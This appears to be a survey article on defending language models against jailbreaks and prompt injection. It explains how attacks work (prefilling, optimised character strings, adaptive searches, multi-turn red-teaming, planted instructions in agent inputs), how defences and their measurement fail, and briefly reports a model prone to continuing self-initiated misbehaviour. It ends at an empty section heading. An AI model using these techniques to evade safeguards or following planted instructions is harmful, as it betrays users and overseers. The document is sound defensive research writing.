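# Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models: what works, how well, and what is in use

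## What jailbreaks and prompt injections are, and where a defence can act

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chatbots and assistants on these models. They train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, and increasingly let them read web pages, open mailboxes and run programs on a user's behalf. These products face two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help it was meant to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the instructions it should obey. The two attacks share many of their causes and some remedies, but differ in who is attacking whom.

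### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user looks for a way to frame a request so that the model provides something its developer has decided to withhold. For example, if a developer has trained a chatbot never to swear, a user might get it to swear by asking for a quarrel between two sailors in a play. This harms nobody, but a user could try the same approach to get information about a nerve agent.

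In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker is a third party who may never use the product and only leaves text where the model will read it, in a web page, an email, a file or a tool's output. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to look for an apartment. One listing contains text planted to make the assistant recommend that apartment, regardless of the user's stated preferences.

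In a direct prompt injection, the user enters the injected instruction. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, reproduces an example by Riley Goodside in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to print a joke phrase instead, and the model printed it. This resembles jailbreaking, since in both cases a user is working against what the developer wanted. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, separate the two by aim: a jailbreaker seeks prohibited content, while a direct injection overrides the application's instructions, which need not break any safety rule, as the translation example shows. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking.

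Some defences work against only one of these attacks, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection. Asking the user to confirm a payment protects the victim of an indirect injection, but it does not stop a jailbreaker, who would simply confirm it. Suspending the user's account stops a jailbreaker for a while, but after an indirect injection it penalises the victim.

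Jailbreaks also vary greatly in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model the company had released that June, distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway, from narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which use one technique to unlock a whole class of harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that universal jailbreaks are the most worrying. A novice who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed help with each of many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a trick that worked once, on one question, would not get them far. The researchers therefore offered people money to find a single technique that would extract answers to ten dangerous questions, and compared the detail of the answers with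 what the same model gave without safeguards.

The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the model is able to do, which is why so much recent work concerns agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. It typically works in a loop, reasoning about the state of the task, calling a tool and reading the result. Each pass through the loop can bring in text that a stranger wrote. OpenAI, describing the risks of browser agents, says that instructions could be planted in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages, and that a hijacked agent could forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files.

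### The early history

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, the day after Goodside had posted the translation trick. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against real products, including the GPT-4 chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. People still wrote most jailbreaks by hand at that time. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with a program that tuned a string of characters on small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The resulting string also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, though only rarely on Claude. Those models have since been replaced, and success rates from 2023 are no guide to current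 products. When Hofer and colleagues applied the same kind of search to prompt injection, the attacks they had tuned on small open models did not carry over to OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Why both attacks are possible

Before each reply, the product's software combines the developer's instructions, the user's messages and anything the tools have fetched into one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Short markers show where each part begins and whom it comes from. Hofer and colleagues explain that, apart from these markers, nothing in the architecture distinguishes a developer's instruction from a line in somebody's email.

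Databases had a similar problem, which has been solved. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers could type SQL commands into a web form and have the database run them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the text can never run as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but a note added to his post in April 2023 describes this as extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C takes much the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, arguing that a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between instructions and data. The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component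 that has privileges and might always be persuaded to misuse them by someone who lacks them.

Developers train models to respect role markers. To measure how much the markers affect a model, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system instructions, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and uses a model's internal activations rather than its text, to identify which markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

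They then ran the probe over a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with all markers removed. When the entire conversation was marked as the user's words, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so how the passage sounded outweighed its label.

The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. This correlation does not establish a cause, but Ye and colleagues also did something closer to an experiment. In a related attack, they reworded the planted text to keep its argument but remove the style it was imitating, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Such probes need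 access to a model's internals, so the probe measurements cannot come from closed commercial models.

Jailbreaks exploit a different weakness. A model assigns a probability $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ to each possible next token $x_{n+1}$, given the tokens $x_{1:n}$ before it, and generates its reply from these probabilities one token at a time. Zou and colleagues note that the text models learn from contains a good deal of objectionable material. Developers then fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) until a refusal is the likely continuation of a harmful request, but the harmful continuation keeps some probability. The model has no code that checks the request against a list of forbidden subjects and stops the program. Rewording the request changes $x_{1:n}$ and therefore the probabilities, which can make a harmful reply more likely.

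*Jailbroken* (2023) gives two reasons why some wordings change the odds so much. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt can exploit a conflict between a model's capabilities, such as following instructions closely, and its safety training. The second is mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities cover more than its safety training did. For example, a model may understand a language in which it has seen hardly any examples of refusing.

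### One request, and the places to stop it

In the apartment hunt example, a user asks an agent with a browser and mailbox access to find a flat under a certain rent and message the landlord. One listing contains a planted instruction.

The earliest defence is applied during training, months before the attack. The developer has taught the model to refuse certain requests, and probably also to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks developer instructions above user instructions and both above text from tools and documents. If the training works, the agent treats the planted line as part of a listing and continues its task.

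The next defence is a classifier on the input. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads prompts, answers or both and decides whether to block them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, such checks run on every request to the Fable models and on everything else the model reads, including memory, connected apps, search results and files, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. When that happens, a less capable model usually answers instead. These classifiers look for dangerous subjects, mainly offensive hacking and biology, so they would not block a line about a flat. Catching that line requires a different kind of detector that looks for text meant to give the model orders, and OpenAI runs automated monitors for this purpose.

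A developer can also inspect the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each token as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to screen all traffic and sends only the suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation.

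A defence can also act on the model's reply. Chatbots display their answers as they generate them, so checking only the finished answer would be too late. Sharma and colleagues built an output classifier that estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

If all of this fails and the agent takes the landlord's line for an order, what happens next depends on the permissions of its tools. OpenAI describes several limits: the user must approve certain links before the agent opens them, programs run in a sandbox (a closed environment where they can do little damage), and the agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase. David C puts the most weight on this layer, specifically on limits that ordinary software enforces and no language model can override. Permissions can stop the agent from following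 a planted instruction to email the user's bank statements to a stranger, but not from following one to warmly recommend a damp flat, because that requires no tool. For the same reason, they do little against a jailbreak in which the harm lies in the text of the answer.

The last stage of defence is monitoring, which happens after the event. Anthropic reviews past usage for patterns of misuse, which can expose someone who spreads a harmful project across many innocent-looking questions. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and their failed attempts leave traces.

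Developers combine these layers because none of them is reliable alone, especially against adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned to beat a particular defence. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and aims to make jailbreaks hard to find and to limit what an attacker can gain from them.

### The two costs

A product that refused every request would be immune to jailbreaks but useless, so developers weigh the protection each defence gives against the harmless requests it blocks (its false positives) and the extra computation it needs, which costs money and can slow the answer.

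Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that it knows are likely harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and people asking about their lab results could be switched to a weaker model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). An update in August 2026 reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. A defence can also make answers worse without blocking anything. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 272 studies and tested nine defences. They found that some of the defences degraded the models' performance on ordinary tasks, and that a defence could even turn a previously safe answer into a harmful one.

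Classifiers, at least, now refuse fewer harmless requests and need less computation. The system that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 increased the share of real traffic that the product refused by 0.38 percentage points, and most of the additional refusals were presumably of harmless requests. It also added 23.7% to the computation. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported a system that flagged 0.05% of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computation of their own earlier classifier. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier classifier needed 50% more computation than the generation before it.

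## How the strength of a defence is measured

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed against it. For the same defence, this rate can be close to 0% or close to 100%, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacks were designed to beat that defence.

### One attempt and many

For jailbreaks, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, start from a list of harmful requests $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The attack $A$ rewrites each request, and the model $M$ answers the rewritten version. The success rate is then

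$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[M(A(h_i)) \text{ breaks the safety policy and answers } h_i\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. An offensive reply that gives the attacker nothing useful therefore doesn't count. In a prompt injection test, the attack succeeds if the agent does what the planted text ordered, such as sending an email, and software can usually check this from the agent's tool calls.

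Attackers can also try again. If a single attempt succeeds in scenario $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the attempts are independent, the expected share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show how much $k$ matters. The security company Gray Swan tested the model with attacks that people had written for a public red-teaming arena. According to the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, Gray Swan kept attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that these attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

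If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in $1-0.953^{10}$, or about 38%, of scenarios, and a hundred attempts in about 99%. The measured figures are lower because scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, and further attempts rarely succeed in the rest. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the others, the expected rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan found.

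Other assumptions fit the same figures. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded in the hard scenarios, the result at a hundred attempts would hardly change, but an attacker who made 10,000 attempts at each scenario would succeed in about 86% of all scenarios. So even if the curve had flattened out by a hundred attempts, the remaining scenarios might not be safe.

Researchers have looked for a general law for this growth, so that they can predict the effect of many attempts from a few. For a single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with $k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that for the average over many prompts, $-\log(\text{ASR@}k)$ falls only as a power of $k$, because some prompts have success rates very close to zero. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is exact, and argues that an apparent switch to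 exponential growth at large $k$ is caused by the limited size of the datasets. In either case, the prediction depends on the hardest prompts, and a short test gives very little information about them.

### What a score of zero means

If none of $n$ independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about $3/n$. At a success rate of $p$, the chance that all $n$ attacks fail is $(1-p)^n$, which equals 5% when $p$ is roughly $3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

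Some tests are much smaller. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 at operating a computer, an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts never succeeded while the model was using extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting). The other success rates at 200 attempts were 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%, all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios. Zero successes in 14 would leave an upper bound of 19% on the true success rate. An older model did worse with extra safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), which would be a difference of one scenario.

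The $3/n$ rule also assumes that future attacks come from the same source as the trials. That assumption fails for an attacker who studies the defence and looks for its weak point.

### Attacks made for the defence

Most papers on defences have used static tests, which run a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued that such tests are misleading and attacked twelve defences with methods adapted to each. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

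Three of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks the text so that the model can tell trusted parts from untrusted ones, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a safety prompt automatically optimised against jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks, the first against jailbreaks and the other two against prompt injection. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters designed to detect attacks.

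The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat the word as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes the calls to instructions in the planted text.

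Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in four ways. All four repeat the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and adjusting the next proposals.

- The gradient method uses the target model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. The researchers found it unreliable and used it only on RPO.
- In the reinforcement learning method, an attacking model makes five successive attempts in each session, and its parameters are updated according to how well they scored. It was also given the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
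- The evolutionary search asks a language model to vary earlier attacks. Another model scores each result from 1 to 10, and the search stops after 800 queries to the defended system.
- The human method was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the results for the seven defences the researchers added to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran the attacks on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks. The static column shows the results for one standard attack text. In the search column, an attack on a scenario counts as successful if any of up to 800 queries succeeded. The median number of queries includes only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

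| Defence | Static success rate | Search success rate | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
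| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The original papers for most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2% on the static AgentDojo test, and a search-based attack raised it to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, they got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence.

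A static test can even make a model with no defence look secure. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, resisted the standard attack text in every scenario, but the search succeeded in 75% of them.

The contestants and the search both attacked 29 scenarios. The contestants together succeeded in all of them, and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search had one run. Only three individuals attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

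Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence against prompting, training on known attacks and filtering, but not against fixing the plan in advance.

The static and search columns also differ in two ways, since the search adapts to the defence and is allowed hundreds of tries. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. It tested eight injection defences on 100 cases, using agents built on two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of outside text and further training. The attacker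 had full access to the models and defences, and optimised a string of characters for each case.

Tailored attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence, even though plain planted instructions had worked on the undefended Llama agent only 9% of the time. For two defences, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings that they had optimised without considering the defence. When the defence was paraphrasing, these strings succeeded against the Llama agent in 8% of cases, compared with 54% for strings tailored to the defence. With a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, the figures were 22% and 61%. Tailoring the strings to the defence therefore made a large difference, even though both kinds were optimised. However, the experiment tested defences only one at a time and on weak models, and few real attackers have as much access as these attacks required.

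He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. For each of several defences, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a Llama model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the static figures cover 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, drawn from a subset that the researchers call vulnerable.

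### Graders, prompts and access

A human or automated grader also has to decide whether an attack worked. This is harder for jailbreaks than for injections, because the grader must judge whether a piece of text is harmful. Chen and colleagues' toolkit includes 19 grading methods.

Hong and colleagues showed that the same answers can get very different scores depending on the grader and what it is given. They saved a model's answers to one jailbreak, in which a helper model disguises the harmful request, and had the same grading model assess them twice. When the grader was given the disguised prompt with each answer, it marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on the helper model. When it was given the original request instead, it marked only 3% to 18% as harmful. A different grader that was given only the answers marked 27% to 61% as harmful.

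In *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define an attack's success in relation to the original request, because a disguise can change a prompt so much that it no longer shows what the attacker wanted. But an answer to a disguised request may look unrelated to the original and still contain something harmful.

The choice of grader can change whether a defence appears to help. In tests by Hong and colleagues, RPO increased successful attacks by 3.2 percentage points when measured with their main grader, but reduced them by 2.0 points when measured with a grader that only checked whether the answer began like a refusal. This check misses harmful answers that open with a warning, and it counts harmless answers as successful attacks if they don't open with a refusal.

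Automated attacks can also exploit a grader's mistakes. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ with a reinforcement learning system, the system learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing much about the defence. For this reason, they checked their successful attacks by hand.

A low success rate can also mean that the model failed to understand the attack. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests, but to an average of only 24.8% of the same requests rewritten using various attacks. In some cases the model could answer a harmful question but could not decode the disguised version.

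The choice of prompts affects the result. Half of the 100 requests in that study were ones that models had often answered without a jailbreak, and half were ones they had mostly refused, so a different mix would have given different rates. The choice of attacks also affects the result. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to an average of 4.7% of requests across 16 attacks, but to 41.8% under the most successful one. An attacker who knows which attack works best will use it, so the average understates the risk.

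The measured strength of a defence also depends on the attacker's access to the model. A black-box attacker sees only what the model returns, while a white-box attacker can also inspect its parameters and internal calculations. More access does not always produce a better attack. Hong and colleagues found that attacks requiring white-box access did better on average than black-box ones against Llama-3.1-8B (55.0% against 39.4%) but worse against Qwen3-8B (30.7% against 44.0%).

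Attacks can also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on a Llama model, their search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence and in 95% with a full description of it.

### What a limited budget measures

One objection to adaptive tests is that real attackers have limited time, money and information. Companies suspend accounts that send many suspicious requests, and an attacker who plants text in a web page may never learn whether an agent followed it. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the confidence scores of the filters it had to evade, which a real product would have little reason to reveal.

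They accept that their aim was to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips should not count as secure in the sense that encryption is. Their results also weaken the objection, because most of the attacks needed few queries. The median on Gemini 2.5 Pro was below 50 queries with every defence they added, and an attacker could make that many attempts in private, using their own account with the same product.

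A defence that can be broken may still be worth having. In one scenario of the human contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. This reduction would help a great deal against an attacker who plants only one text, but much less against one prepared to make several hundred attempts. Nasr and colleagues regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attacks.

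A test with a fixed budget therefore measures how much effort an attack takes. Its result is a lower bound on what an attacker with more resources could achieve, and is useful only if the report states the number of attempts and what access and feedback the attacker had. Such tests can still show progress. Anthropic ran the same adaptive attacker against two of its models in coding tasks, both with extended thinking and no extra safeguards. The attacker succeeded 17.7% of the time with a single attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 10% of the time with 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5.

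## Training models to refuse harmful requests

Training is the only defence that changes the model itself. Most training methods add little or no computation to each answer once training is finished. Xu and colleagues count fine-tuning among the most common defences in research, and say its main drawback is that developers must repeat it for every new model. The methods below build on one another, and most respond to a weakness that attackers found in an earlier one.

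### Refusal examples and preferences

The simplest method is to collect harmful requests, write a suitable refusal for each, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ until those refusals become likely. For a request $x$ and a refusal made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$.

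Preference training usually follows, in which people compare two answers to the same request. A separate reward model $r$ learns to score the preferred answer $y^+$ above the rejected answer $y^-$ by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described this procedure. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgements of harmfulness with a model's judgements, based on written principles.

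Refusal training works well against people who simply ask, but badly against people who adapt their attacks to the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion picked a method to suit each model and got harmful answers to all 50 of their test requests from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and several others. For most models, they combined a written template with a random search, of up to 10,000 steps per request, for a string of characters that made the model more likely to start its answer by complying. The search would not work on the Claude models of the time because they did not reveal token probabilities. Writing the beginning of Claude's answer for it was one method that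 worked.

### Why the first few tokens matter

Supplying the beginning of an answer is known as prefilling. It works because refusal training acts mostly on the first few tokens, as Qi, Panda and colleagues showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They took harmful answers and compared a chat model with the base model from which its developer had trained it. At each position $t$ they measured how far apart the two models' predictions of the next token were:

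$$D_t = \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

This quantity is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. It was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards. The chat model had learned to avoid starting a harmful answer, but once part of one was written, it continued much as the base model would have.

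They also ran the reverse experiment on the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training. It gave harmful answers to about 69% of their requests, but to only about 5% when they started its answers with "I cannot fulfill", because text that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one. Training can therefore make a whole refusal likely just by making its first few words more likely, so $L_{\text{refuse}}$ falls with hardly any change to the later tokens.

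An attacker who writes the first $k$ tokens of the answer skips the positions where refusal training changed the model most. The model draws its next token from $p_\theta(y_{k+1} \mid x, y_{1:k})$, where $y_{1:k}$ is the attacker's text. On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, five prefilled tokens produced harmful answers about 42% of the time and forty tokens about 57%. Consumer chat apps don't normally let users write the model's side of the conversation, but some programming interfaces have, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it. The same weakness helps explain attacks that change only the prompt, since Zou's and Andriushchenko's teams searched for strings that would make the model begin its answer by agreeing.

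To teach the model to refuse partway through an answer, Qi and colleagues trained it on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. Prefilling then succeeded less than 5% of the time at every prefill length they tested, and optimised strings succeeded about half as often as before. This is a real improvement, but they tested it on only one small model. Tests of other defences may miss the problem entirely. Xu and colleagues, for example, exclude prefilling from the attacks they consider.

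Recent models still have this weakness to some degree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same parameters but have different outer safeguards, describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks". Mythos 5 is also more likely to continue text in which it has supposedly begun to misbehave on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also observed this tendency, though Anthropic does not consider it entirely new or actively dangerous.

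In these tests, the automated investigator could write whole turns of the conversation on the model's behalf, not just a few opening words. The card also includes another Claude model's review of the assessment, which lists prefilling among the areas where Mythos 5 had got worse. According to the review, Anthropic had expected some of these regressions as a result of improving other things, but the review does not specify which. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, so it presumably has the same tendency. Whether an attacker can use it depends on the outer safeguards and on whether the interface accepts prefilled text.

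### Training on jailbreaks that worked

If a model fails on prompts unlike its training examples, an obvious response is to find such prompts and train on them. In adversarial training, a developer searches for jailbreaks that beat the current model, adds them to the training data with a refusal as the correct answer, trains, and searches again. The aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L_{\text{refuse}}\big(\theta;\, a(x)\big)\Big].$$

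The inner maximisation finds the rewriting $a(x)$ of the request $x$ that the model is least likely to refuse, and the outer minimisation trains the model to refuse that one too. The method's main limitation is that $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the attacks that the developer's search can produce.

Training a model against one kind of attack can protect it less well against others, as an early example shows. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained R2D2, a seven-billion-parameter model, against a pool of strings that a gradient search kept updating. Attacks of the kind used in training succeeded about 6% of the time, compared with about 30% against Llama 2 13B, one of the most resistant open models then available. The benefit was smaller for attacks that looked different, such as those in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. A few months later,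 Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked R2D2 and succeeded on every request.

The search also takes a lot of computation, since each round of training needs fresh attacks and each attack may take hundreds of steps. One way to reduce this is to attack the model's internal activations directly instead of searching for prompts.

### Training on internal representations

Latent adversarial training does this. Divide the model into its earlier layers $f_\theta$, which turn the request into activations, and its later layers $g_\theta$, which turn the activations into an answer. Training then solves

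$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y_{\text{refusal}}\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is a disturbance added to the activations and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Because activations are continuous numbers, calculus gives the most damaging direction in a few steps, whereas a search through prompts has to try one discrete token after another. The hope is that many different jailbreaks disturb the activations in similar ways, so that a model trained to refuse despite $\delta$ will also resist prompts that nobody has thought of. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version that pushes the activations towards a particular harmful answer. They reported better resistance than R2D2 with far less computation.

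Training with circuit breakers doesn't simulate an attacker. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that attacks vary endlessly but all have to make the model produce harmful text, which the model must represent internally as it produces it. If training scrambles those representations, the method of attack should not matter.

The method needs two sets of text. One, $x_s$, contains harmful requests with harmful answers. The other, $x_r$, contains material on which the model should stay as it is, mainly ordinary conversations and some refusals. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a small set of added parameters in a second copy. Writing $h_0(x)$ for the frozen model's activations at chosen layers and $h_\theta(x)$ for those of the model in training, the loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

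$$L = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_s), h_\theta(x_s))\big) \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\big\|h_0(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2 .$$

The first term applies to harmful text. The cosine is 1 when the new activations point in the same direction as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns them away from their original direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so turning them past a right angle does not reduce the loss further. The second term penalises any change on the ordinary text, measured as the distance between old and new activations. Over the course of training, the weights shift from $\alpha$ on the first term alone to $\alpha/2$ on each.

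A model trained in this way may begin a harmful answer that then turns into nonsense. Because the scrambling applies throughout the answer, the method should also help against prefilling, which ordinary refusal training handles badly. In the original tests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate across a range of attacks by about 87% on Mistral 7B and 90% on Llama 3 8B, with almost no loss on standard tests of ability.

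Later attacks succeeded much more often. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate by making a few simple changes to one of the original attacks. That attack directly alters the numerical form of the input and requires full access to the model. The reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues also reached 100%, using only prompts.

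In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced human red-teamers to attack defended models over several turns of conversation. The red-teamers succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful behaviours, against defences that had reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks with one message. The defences included circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. They probably failed because the harmful training texts were mostly direct requests with direct answers, and a harmful answer that emerges gradually in a long conversation may have rather different activations.

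Long conversations are also a problem for conventionally trained models. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of open-weight models, found the widest gaps between resistance to single-turn and multi-turn attacks in models such as Llama, whose developer leaves much of the safety work to its customers. The gap was narrower for Google's small Gemma 3 model. The researchers infer that training priorities may explain the difference, but they compared finished models that differ in many other ways.

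### Reasoning over a written policy

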